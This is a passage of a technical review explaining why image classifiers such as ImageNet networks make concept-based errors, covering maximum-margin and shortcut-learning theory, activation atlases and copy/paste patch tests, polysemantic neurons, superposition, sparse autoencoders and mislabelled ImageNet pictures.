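### Why small weights favour a large cue

The margin of an example is $y\,(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the classifier's list of weights. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the score is further from the boundary. If some linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss keeps increasing the weights, and their direction approaches the solution of

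$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

This is the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights of all the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

Relying on the object takes a weight of 1, which adds 1 to $\|w\|^2$. The cue is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 has the same effect and adds only 0.01. The cue gets the exceptions wrong, but the noise entries can fix that cheaply. Take the noise of each exception, multiply it by the exception's label, add up the results and use a small multiple of the sum as the noise weights:

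$$w_\delta = \gamma \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{exceptions}} y_i\,\delta_i$$

This sum includes each exception's own noise, so the weights raise that exception's margin by about $\gamma d$. The noise of any other example is unrelated to the sum, so its products mostly cancel, and that example's margin changes only by something on the order of $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$ for $k$ exceptions. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the correction strongly affects the exceptions and hardly affects other examples.

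In a hypothetical case, there are 2,000 training examples, ten of them exceptions, with 1,000 noise entries, $B = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.005$.

| | Margin when the cue is right | Margin on a training exception | Added to $\|w\|^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue, with a weight of 0.3 | +3 | −3 | 0.09 |
| Noise weights | 0, give or take 0.5 | +5, give or take 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cue and noise together | about 3 | about 2 | 0.34 |
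| Object alone, with a weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using the cue and the noise, the model can classify all 2,000 examples correctly with about a third of the squared weight it would need using the object. On a new exception, though, the noise contributes roughly zero and the cue contributes −3, so the model misclassifies it.

The true minimum would use some of all three. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it still gives the cue more influence than the object ($B w_z > w_y$) if the training set is large enough, exceptions make up less than a tenth of it, $d$ is large relative to the number of exceptions, and $B$ is large enough. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%.

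Many earlier accounts gave overparameterisation as a cause. An overparameterised model has more adjustable weights than training examples, so it can easily memorise the examples for which the cue is wrong. Overparameterisation is not necessary for the effect, since the run above had 300 weights and 1,000 examples, but it does let a model memorise with smaller weights. In the invented example, doubling the number of noise entries would halve the total squared weight on them. Having 40 exceptions instead of ten would raise that total to 1, and combining the cue with memorised noise in this way would no longer require less squared weight than using the object.

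### What changes when the margins are equal

The recipe in the table produces unequal margins, about 3 for most examples and 2 for the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that this inequality is essential in their setting. If there are more examples than entries and every margin equals $b$, the only possible weights are $b$ for the object and zero for everything else. Equal margins give one equation per example, $w \cdot x_i = b\,y_i$. The object-only weights satisfy all of these equations, and with random noise and more equations than unknowns, no other weights do.

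They then changed the loss to penalise margins beyond a threshold and trained networks on the usual benchmarks, keeping the pictures and labels the same. With four versions of the loss, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. These are averages of only two runs, and the CelebA result for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Under ordinary training, different combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) also changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points.

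Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, get a similar effect without changing the loss. They keep a trained network's penultimate layer fixed and fit a new linear classifier to it. They show that the more the training pictures vary along a direction in that layer, the smaller the $\|w\|^2$ needed to use it. In the notation of the artificial data, a large $B$ means a large variance. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the layer so that the pictures vary equally in all directions. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without using information about the pictures' backgrounds. Holstege and colleagues also show that whitening makes the maximum-margin problem penalise large margins, which connects it to the equal-margin result. Whitening made no significant difference on a text benchmark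 where the misleading cue is a negation word, perhaps because negation is not a high-variance feature.

There is a reason to doubt that margins are the whole explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study a linear network whose training examples form clusters, and find that the cue can dominate even when the loss controls the margins. For clusters at right angles to each other, the weight that the trained network gives to cluster $k$ has the size

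$$\frac{\pi_k\,\|\mu_k\|}{s^2 + \pi_k\,\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\|\mu_k\|$ is the distance of its centre from zero and $s^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Suppose both centres are at distance 1 and $s^2 = 0.5$. A cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 10% gets 0.17. If the examples within each cluster were identical ($s^2 = 0$), both would get 1. So the majority's size matters only because the examples vary.

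This seems compatible with the equal-margin theorem, because the object entry in Puli and colleagues' data is always exactly +1 or −1. Birds in photographs differ in pose, size and lighting, so a real network may be unable to achieve equal margins using only the bird.

### Simplicity bias and a cue that crowds out the object

An older account is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complicated ones. A cue such as a background colour is often simpler than the object. In a well-known demonstration from 2020, each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Both indicate the label, but the trained network relies on the digit. Yunis (2026) revisits this demonstration in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, using a training method that pushes successive networks towards different features. The middle layers of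 the later networks held substantially more information about the photographs than those of the early ones, although the images had not changed.

Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the start of training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. In their data, the cue and the object are equally simple because each is a single entry in the list.

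*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) offers an answer for one small network. Each example is a list of $d$ entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither entry predicts the label on its own. The third entry is the cue, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining entries are noise. The network has two layers and sees fresh examples at every step, so it cannot succeed by memorising exceptions, as the linear classifier did.

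Very early in training, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output. The two then reinforce each other, and the cue weight grows exponentially. The part of the network that computes XOR also grows roughly exponentially, but the fixed push that starts this growth is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the time the cue dominates the output, the XOR part has hardly grown.

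For most of the remaining training, the cue slows the growth of the XOR part. Most examples already have large margins, so their loss is close to zero and they have little effect on the weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the main term in the growth of the XOR part shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the cue produces. The network therefore learns less about the true rule as the cue gets stronger.

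They prove that if the network trains for as long as it would need to learn XOR without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions as $d$ grows. The proof requires a correlation so strong that the fraction $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, which means exceptions must become rarer as the lists get longer. No fixed percentage of exceptions meets this condition, including the 5% in Waterbirds.

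With a fixed percentage the outcome can be much better. In simulations with 100 entries and ten neurons, some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps when exceptions were common enough, while others kept the cue. For a simplified single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how fast the XOR part grows once the cue has levelled off:

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

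This gives a rate of 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, 0.014 when 0.1% are, and zero when none are. So when exceptions are rare, the network learns the true rule much more slowly but still learns it eventually.

### How many pictures it takes to abandon a cue

If exceptions are what eventually teach the true rule, collecting more pictures should help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when it does. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts: the rule itself, which takes $L$ bits, and the corrections for what the rule fails to predict, which take an average of $H$ bits per picture. The total for $N$ pictures is $L + N H$. A simple cue has a small $L$ and a larger $H$, so it gives the shorter description when $N$ is small.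 The object takes over at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{object}} - L_{\text{cue}}}{H_{\text{cue}} - H_{\text{object}}}$$

Suppose a two-class object rule is always right but takes 6,000 bits more to describe than the cue (an invented figure). If the cue fails in 5% of pictures, correcting its errors takes an average of 0.29 bits per picture, and the switch to the object rule comes at about 21,000 pictures. If the cue fails in 1%, the switch comes at about 74,000, and if it fails in 0.1%, at more than half a million. If it never fails, the switch never happens. This may partly explain why extra camera-trap pictures from the same places improved accuracy at new places so little in Beery and colleagues' study.

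More training data can also make the problem worse. Some features are harder to learn than the object but predict the training labels even better, such as small details that reveal where someone took a picture. With few pictures, a network won't learn these features, because the improvement in its predictions doesn't outweigh the added length of the rule. With enough pictures it does, and the network switches from using the object to using a feature that fails elsewhere.

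Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. They added a colour as an easy cue and a set of watermark patterns as a difficult one. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to digit shape in one experiment and from digit shape to watermark in the other. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across different noise levels and numbers of watermark patterns.

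The fit is very good, but the prediction depends on how networks learn, because the researchers estimated $L$ by training networks on each feature separately and measuring how quickly they learned it. "Simple" therefore means quick to learn for this kind of network with this kind of training. The theory also compares rules that each use a single type of feature, whereas the real networks switched gradually and used a mix of features around the switching point.

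### From two classes to a thousand

Nearly all of this work uses two classes and one planted cue. In the peafowl case, the cue comes from one class and the object from another, and there are 998 other classes.

An experiment by Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, comes closer. They trained a small network on images of the ten handwritten digits, adding a bright pixel whose position depended on the digit, so either the shape or the pixel was enough to identify the class. They tested the network on digits that carried the pixel of a different class. After training with stochastic gradient descent, the network classified these images by shape more often than by pixel. After training with Muon, an optimiser that rescales each update to have equal strength in all its directions, it classified them by pixel more often.

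The training images were identical, so the optimiser alone determined which of the two features the network relied on. The result also complicates the simplicity-bias explanation. Gradient descent learns the strongest feature first, which helped while the pixel was faint, but it did worse than Muon when the pixel was brighter.

Part of the argument carries over to a thousand classes directly. Take the final layer alone, and suppose the concept directions are fixed and at right angles to each other. One training step on a picture with label $y$ changes the weight that class $k$ gives to concept $i$ by

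$$\Delta\beta_{k,i} = \eta\, a_i\,(\mathbf{1}[k = y] - p_k)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_i$ is the amount of the concept, $p_k$ is the probability the network currently gives class $k$, and the bracketed 1 counts only for the correct class. At the start, each of the thousand classes has a probability of about 0.001. A picture of a fire truck with firemen therefore raises the weight of firemen for "fire truck" by $0.999\,\eta a_i$ and lowers it for each other class by $0.001\,\eta a_i$. The gap between "fire truck" and every other class widens by the same amount, $\eta a_i$.

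"Peafowl" is one of those other classes. Its training pictures contain no firemen, so $a_i = 0$ and they do not change these weights. An association that the network learned entirely from fire trucks therefore counts against all 999 other classes, and only pictures of firemen with a different label could correct it. The analysis in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* supports the point about correction. Pictures that a network already labels correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect on its weights, so the correction has to come from pictures where the cue points to the wrong class.

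The preference for small weights also applies when a cue has no exceptions. Suppose that firemen and the truck always appear together, and that the firemen activate the penultimate layer twice as strongly as the truck does. The smallest weights that reach a given score then draw 80% of it from the firemen and 20% from the truck, because the shares are proportional to the squares of the strengths. Removing the truck therefore leaves most of the score. Whether the remaining score is higher than the peafowl score depends on how the peafowl class divided its own score between the bird and its usual surroundings, which are also missing.

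The size of these effects in a real network is much less clear. The theorems cover only linear classifiers and one two-layer network, all with two labels. They also treat the strength of the cue as fixed, whereas a deep network learns its penultimate layer, so the strength of the firemen cue there depends on training. None of these studies runs a direct test, which would train an ImageNet classifier with equalised margins and count how often it still labels bird feeders "hummingbird" or firemen "fire truck".

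The assumption that the object alone determines the label also fails for some ImageNet pictures. Even an ideal predictor would have to use the hockey players to recognise many of the "puck" pictures. The training view is most convincing for pictures where the object is in full view, such as those of the peafowl.

### Co-occurrence is still necessary

All of these accounts need the cue and the class to appear together in the training pictures. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, put the requirement in a single condition. In a simplified model of early training, the network learns the cue faster than the object if

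$$\beta^s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the cue and the object, and $\alpha$ is the share of pictures in which the cue matches the label. At $\alpha = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the cue has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the object. At 0.6 it has to be more than five times as strong. At 0.5, where the cue carries no information about the label, no strength is enough. When Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, the scores it produced from the background alone did settle much sooner than those from the bird alone.

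On the training view, therefore, firemen contribute to the prediction "fire truck" because they appeared with fire trucks, but how often they appeared together does not determine how much they contribute.

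## The view that one internal detector serves unlike things

Some errors seem to involve a concept and a class that never appeared together in training, so neither a skewed set of images nor a biased training procedure could have created the association. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues pasted a small photograph of a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the network changed its answer to "great white shark". ImageNet's shark pictures presumably contain no baseballs. They attribute the error to a detector inside the network that responds both to the red stitching on a ball and to the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. The ball activates this detector, which counts towards "great white shark".

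### How an activation atlas compares two classes

The network is InceptionV1, which won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet competition. Each of its layers processes a picture in overlapping patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch. Carter and colleagues ran one million ImageNet pictures through the network and kept the list for one random patch per picture. They placed the lists on a flat map with similar lists close together, divided the map into a grid and averaged the lists in each cell. For each average, they used optimisation to make a small image that produces a similar list. The grid of these images is the activation atlas.

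To estimate how much a list $h$ contributes to the logit of class $k$, they multiply each number in it by the rate at which that number changes the logit, and add up the products. To compare two classes, they subtract one contribution from the other:

$$h\cdot\nabla_h f_k \;-\; h\cdot\nabla_h f_l$$

The horizontal axis shows how much one patch of an image, rather than a named concept, contributes to the difference between two classes' logits. Images that favour one class lie on one side, and images that favour the other lie on the opposite side. Most of the results are unsurprising. The useful ones are images far to one side that seem unrelated to the class they favour.

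### Air tanks, baseballs and noodles

Carter and colleagues compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver" and found that clear tubes favoured "snorkel", while something round, shiny and metallic favoured "scuba diver". The metallic feature also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive", and they concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. When they pasted a similar-looking object into a snorkelling picture, the network's answer changed to "scuba diver". They use the term "multi-use" features for detectors that react to very different things that look alike.

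The idea of using a baseball came from comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark". The detector that suggested it contributed to the classes for many kinds of ball, most strongly to "baseball". Pasting a small baseball into an image changed the model's answer to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

It may seem odd that a ball should produce "shark" first, but the gap formula accounts for it. Suppose each unit of baseball adds 1.5 to the logit of "great white shark", 4 to that of "baseball" and nothing to that of "grey whale". (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the ball hides nothing important.)

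| Amount of baseball | "Grey whale" | "Great white shark" | "Baseball" | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 | grey whale |
| 1 | 12 | 11.5 | 6 | grey whale |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 10 | great white shark |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 18 | baseball |

The ball raises the score for "baseball" much more than the score for "great white shark", but the sea and the large grey body have already given "great white shark" a high score. A shared detector therefore causes the most errors between classes whose scores are already close.

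In the third case, the network associated noodles more with "wok" than with "frying pan". Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan moved the network towards "wok", though less effectively than the other patches. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more pictures of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. If so, noodles are an ordinary spurious shared feature, like the water jets of fireboats and fountains. Such a cue looks much the same in the atlas as a multi-use feature, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

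For each comparison, they also tested a set of ten patches, including the example above, on 1,000 training pictures of the class to be changed. The network gave about two in five pictures the intended label. The share rose to about one in two when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each picture. These figures don't show how common such errors are, because people picked the patches by hand for one network and not every comparison between classes revealed such a patch.

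### Patches from an image generator

Finding the baseball depended on someone noticing it. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an image generator to suggest candidates. Earlier work fooled networks with adversarial patches, small squares whose pixels an algorithm adjusts until the network gives a chosen wrong answer, but these patches usually look like noise. Casper and colleagues adjusted the values inside a generator rather than the pixels, which makes the patch more likely to consist of shapes a person can describe. The algorithm pastes the patch at random places into pictures of one class and changes the generator's values to raise the network's probability for another class.

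The patches designed to change the network's answer from "bee" to "fly" showed coloured circles. Such patches might work through a faint pattern that nobody notices rather than the circles, so the researchers ran a copy/paste test with a real object, which would not contain the hidden pattern. When they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

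Without the bee, the circles seem to have much less effect. Patches that turned "traffic light" into "fly" looked different, and the natural objects they suggested did not produce "fly" as the answer. A bee already has most of a fly's features, so the circles need to add only a little. (The circles might resemble a fly's eyes, but that is a guess.) The examples in the paper are also the best six of 50 pictures per test, after trying up to ten objects for most of them, so they are good evidence that such errors exist but can't reliably show how often they happen.

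### Automating the search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. For each pair of a true class and a target class, their procedure works as follows:

1. Train 30 synthetic patches with an image generator and keep the ten that work best.
2. Run these ten and 265,457 natural images through the network, and record the penultimate layer for each.
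3. Discard any natural image for which the network ranks the target class among its ten likeliest labels. Of the rest, keep the 300 whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to one of the synthetic patches.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random places into 50 pictures of the true class, and keep the ten that raise the probability of the target class most.

A pasted patch covers about 15% of the picture. The insertion success rate is the share of pictures that get the target label with the patch minus the share that get that label without it.

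The procedure found working patches for all nine copy/paste errors known from earlier work on ImageNet, including the three from the atlas. Casper and colleagues then ran it on 5,000 pairs, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes their ResNet18 most confuses it with. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. For all but one of the pairs, some natural patch produced the target label in at least one picture.

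For comparison, they put patches cut from the centre of target-class pictures through the same screening, and 10.4% of those reached a success rate of 50%. So natural patches that mostly showed something else worked about two-thirds as often as pieces of the target class itself. (Both figures are probably somewhat high, because the procedure appears to choose the best patches on the same 50 pictures that it uses to measure them.)

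The method nearly failed between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to get pictures of ten kinds of clothing classified as ten traffic-related objects, such as "street sign" and "tow truck". Only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded in at least half of the pictures, although the synthetic patches usually did.

That seems to conflict with the example of the peafowl among firemen, since peafowl and fire trucks are also unrelated. Part of the difference may come from the third step of the procedure, which would discard a photograph of firemen because "fire truck" would probably be among its ten most likely labels. This filter removes the concepts that most strongly trigger the target class by themselves, which are the harmful spurious features. The search is therefore better suited to finding weak cues between similar classes than strong cues between unrelated ones.

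### Cats in cartons and birds as killer whales

Casper and colleagues divide the errors from the 2022 search by likely cause. They attribute two to the dataset. Cats make the network label envelopes as "carton", and young children make it label a bicycle built for two as "tricycle". They attribute three others to the network's representation. Black and white birds push it towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab". The network presumably treats things that look alike in some respect as equivalent.

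The division between errors attributed to the dataset and the other errors is plausible, but it is based on looking at the patches, and nobody counted cats in the training pictures of cartons. One small experiment in the same paper is consistent with the division. Casper and colleagues had one model caption each patch and another summarise what the captions had in common. For the errors attributed to the dataset, where the patches share an object, the summaries correctly named cats and children. For the other errors, where the patches look alike, the summaries named the birds and the cars but omitted their colours, and they gave no common theme for the parallel lines.

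A strange pairing is weak evidence for a shared detector, because relabelled pictures can teach a network almost any pairing. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) relabelled training pictures that happened to contain a fork as "cicada". They did this for about one picture in 1,500 and then trained the network further. Afterwards, forks produced "cicada" with a success rate of 31%. Three similar pairings, such as sandwiches with "cellphone", reached 37% to 43%. Forks don't look much like cicadas, so the labels alone must have created that link. Someone who found it with a copy/paste test, without knowing about the relabelling, could easily have mistaken it for a quirk of the representation.

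The same uncertainty applies to the baseball. The shark pictures may contain no baseballs, but they contain plenty of mouths, and the detector is active for those. If we count how often the detector is active in each class, instead of how often baseballs appear, the error does follow from the training statistics. MaungMaung and colleagues raised a similar problem with hummingbird feeders and red flowers. On the multi-use view, the class is associated with whatever the detector responds to, which may not match any concept that people would list.

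### What a pasted patch hides and adds

There are two objections to copy/paste tests. The patch may hide part of the original object, so the network makes a mistake for lack of evidence. Or the patch may add a second object, and a network that has to give one label could reasonably name either.

To address the first objection, Carter and colleagues compared each of their patches with a patch of random noise that hides the same amount of the picture. Noise is an imperfect comparison, since a baseball might also lower the score of "grey whale" because it is a recognisable object that does not belong in the sea. The runner-up would then become the top answer even if the stitching had no effect. Natural patches chosen at random would be a better control, especially for the 5,000 pairs, where the target is always already one of the most likely wrong answers.

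The second objection fails for the baseball, because "great white shark" describes neither the whale nor the ball. It is stronger for some of the automated results. In one case, patches that changed "hippopotamus" to "Indian elephant" showed African elephants. The patches passed the filter because the network did not rank "Indian elephant" among its ten most likely labels for them. This error is hardly surprising, and some of the 6.9% will be like it.

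A pasted object's effect on the label also seems to depend on the rest of the picture. In Casper and colleagues' 2021 experiments, which used random target classes and patches covering a sixteenth of the picture, pasting in a real picture of the target class gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%. The 10.4% in the later control comes from larger patches, similar classes and a selection of the best. So a second object alone rarely decides the label at these sizes. Generating the whole picture with the concept in it, as in the peafowl test, avoids the pasted edges but introduces other differences.

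### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes one in the network Inception V3 that responds strongly to apples, sports and net-like patterns. It reports some polysemanticity in most of the neurons it analysed in the same late layer. Apples and nets don't look alike, so polysemanticity covers more than the atlas's multi-use features.

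Sometimes one detector responds to unlike things because they are related in meaning. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. These neurons responded to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and as a written word. The researchers also showed that CLIP could identify an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. The model used one representation for an object and its name, which look nothing alike.

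*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell whether a channel detects one concept shared by two classes or two separate concepts. A channel is a detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. Hesse and colleagues take a channel that matters for two classes and measure how much each channel in the layer below contributes to it, separately for pictures of each class. If the two sets of contributions are similar, the channel probably detects one thing that both classes have, such as a dog's nose. If their cosine similarity is below 0.5, Hesse and colleagues conclude that the channel detects two different things.

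In a ResNet-50, one channel mattered for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its profiles for the two classes had a similarity of 0.47. Hesse and colleagues split it into two new channels, one with the connections that matter for clocks and one with those that matter for cauliflowers. A third channel subtracted what the two had in common to keep the original value unchanged. Across all the polysemantic channels in the layer, each new channel was active at 114% or 125% of the original level for its own class, and at −9% or −21% for the other.

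Splitting the channel makes it easier to understand but can't correct an error. The new channels still add up to the same total, which the class weights multiply as before, so a cauliflower adds as much to "digital clock" as it did before the split. Applying the procedure to the baseball example could show whether stitching and teeth reach their detector through the same lower-level channels. If they do, the network has a single concept at that point, something like "jagged red and white pattern", where people see two.

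### Superposition

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than a layer has numbers. The concept directions then can't all be at right angles to each other. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that a ResNet-18 reads 1,000 logits from a layer of only 512 numbers. For directions of length one, the reading for concept $j$ is

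$$v_j\cdot\phi(x) = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the true amount of the concept. The sum is interference from every other concept in the picture whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. It is usually small because any one picture contains few concepts. Hesse and colleagues expect superposition mainly between things that rarely appear together, such as a beak and a car mirror. A picture that combines them would then cause a new kind of error, because the two rarely appeared together in the training pictures.

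Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so an object present with a strength of 10 would add about 0.4 to the reading for an unrelated concept. That is seldom enough to change a label. An algorithm can have a much larger effect by making hundreds of small overlaps push in the same direction. This may be why synthetic patches worked between clothing and traffic objects while natural ones almost never did. A strong link, such as the one between stitching and teeth, needs a much larger overlap than crowding alone would produce. Their similar appearance could explain that larger overlap.

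In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps alone. It nearly matched the attacks that an algorithm found by trial, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Attacks also transferred between networks more often when their directions were arranged similarly, with success rising from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the training data influence that arrangement. Even interference between unrelated concepts can therefore produce the same errors in different networks, so finding an error in several networks does not show that the concept and the class appeared together in the training data.

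In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that more superposition made small artificial networks easier to fool. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small pixel changes, reduced superposition in these networks. It also had effects that suggest less superposition in ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, but Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in those models to see how the errors changed.

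If superposition caused most concept errors, adversarially trained networks should make fewer of them. The 2021 study by Casper and colleagues found that such training helped against their generated patches. But on Spurious ImageNet, the two adversarially trained ResNet50s did worse than an ordinary one, probably in part because they are less accurate overall. Still, superposition seems to have little to do with why graffiti without trains, or feeders, mislead networks.

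### Do the features come apart?

If a neuron mixes several concepts, they may still be separate along other directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for those directions. It turns a layer's list of numbers $h$ into a new list $z$, usually a longer one, and then reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Its training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and the second term penalises using many entries of $z$ at once. Each entry should then stand for one recurring thing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to early layers of the network behind the atlas and managed to split some of its polysemantic neurons.

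The most thorough test on a vision model is *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses CLIP. It scores each unit by how similar the pictures that activate it are to one another. In a survey of 1,000 questions about which of two units was more focused, people's answers matched the score 79% of the time. About 90% of the autoencoder's units scored higher than the original neurons, even when the autoencoder had no more units than the layer it was decomposing. Much of the mixing therefore comes from how neurons carry the information, which can often be separated.

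The separation loses some information. At the study's usual setting, the reconstruction captured about 67% of the variation in the original numbers, and at the strictest setting it captured only 31%. The lost part could include whatever distinguishes baseballs from sharks. The score also relies on another vision model, DINOv2, to measure how similar the pictures are. If DINOv2 also rates stitching and teeth as similar, a unit that responds to both will count as having one meaning. The score is therefore a better test for mixtures like phones and rulers than for look-alikes.

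Later work has had mixed results. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) obtained more consistent units from a ResNet-18 by changing the training objective to favour features that already had a single meaning. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on the last feature stage of an aircraft classifier and found that some features were interpretable while others still mixed several things.

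Even a unit that seems to detect only one thing may have a hidden second use, because researchers usually name a unit after the pictures that activate it most. A detector whose top pictures all show shark mouths would be named "shark mouth" even if baseballs also activated it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead gives a blank white picture to a model that can describe images, switches on a single feature, and has the model describe the picture. The description then depends on how the feature affects later parts of the model, which is more relevant to errors than the pictures that activate it.

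None of these studies tests whether networks with better-separated features make fewer cross-class errors. If a network had separate features for baseball stitching and shark teeth, the error would come from the class weights, which raise the "great white shark" score for both. If both patterns activated the same features, the last layer could not distinguish them with any weights.

### Distinct concepts and confused labels

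Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, come closest to linking separation with errors. They trained two kinds of network to recognise 20 common labels in everyday photographs, where one picture can have several labels. They define the distinctiveness of two concepts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their directions, so it is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles. For each kind of network they compared a well-performing version with a poor one. These are the results for the label "person":

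| Network | Concept distinctiveness | Confusion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, good version | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| VGG-16, good version | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| ResNet50, poor version | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, poor version | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Greater distinctiveness goes with less confusion in all four rows, as one would expect if shared detectors cause errors. But the comparison covers only one label and four networks, and the good versions are also more accurate, at 83% and 84% against 58% and 53% for the poor ones. Better training could have made the concepts more distinct and the labels less confused without either causing the other.

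Co-occurrence is also hard to rule out as an explanation in these photographs. The poorly performing ResNet50 confuses "person" most with "backpack", and 91% of the pictures with a backpack also show a person. People and backpacks don't look alike, so their directions may overlap only because the two often appear together.

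## The view that many such errors reflect the labels or sensible use of context

The most deflationary view of concept errors is that many come from wrong or incomplete labels, or from the classifier making a reasonable guess from the surroundings when the object is hard to make out, as a person would. For example, one ImageNet photograph shows an ox with a barn and a fence. Its label is "ox", so a classifier that answers "barn" is marked wrong even though the barn is in plain view.

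### How many labels are wrong

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. Annotators drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first sight and belong to one of the 1,000 classes. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of pictures that show no ImageNet class. A third of the pictures show more than one class.

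Wrong labels are especially common among the pictures that classifiers get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found 1,892 validation pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier predicted a class that was present. Errors shared by all 66 classifiers are an extreme case, though. Of the pictures that one ResNet-50 got wrong, 28% had a wrong label.

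This weakens one argument for blaming the training images. When many networks fail on the same test picture, a wrong label may be the reason, and they need not share an association. (Spurious ImageNet escapes this problem, because two people checked that each picture lacked the class object.)

But when a label is wrong, the classifier's answer can be wrong too. According to the new annotations, 4,150 pictures show at least one ImageNet class but not the one in the original label. EVA-02, the most accurate classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, named a class that was present in about 1,400 of them. That alone should have raised its accuracy by almost three percentage points, but its accuracy rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. It must therefore have lost credit on at least roughly as many other pictures, where it had given the same wrong answer as the original label.

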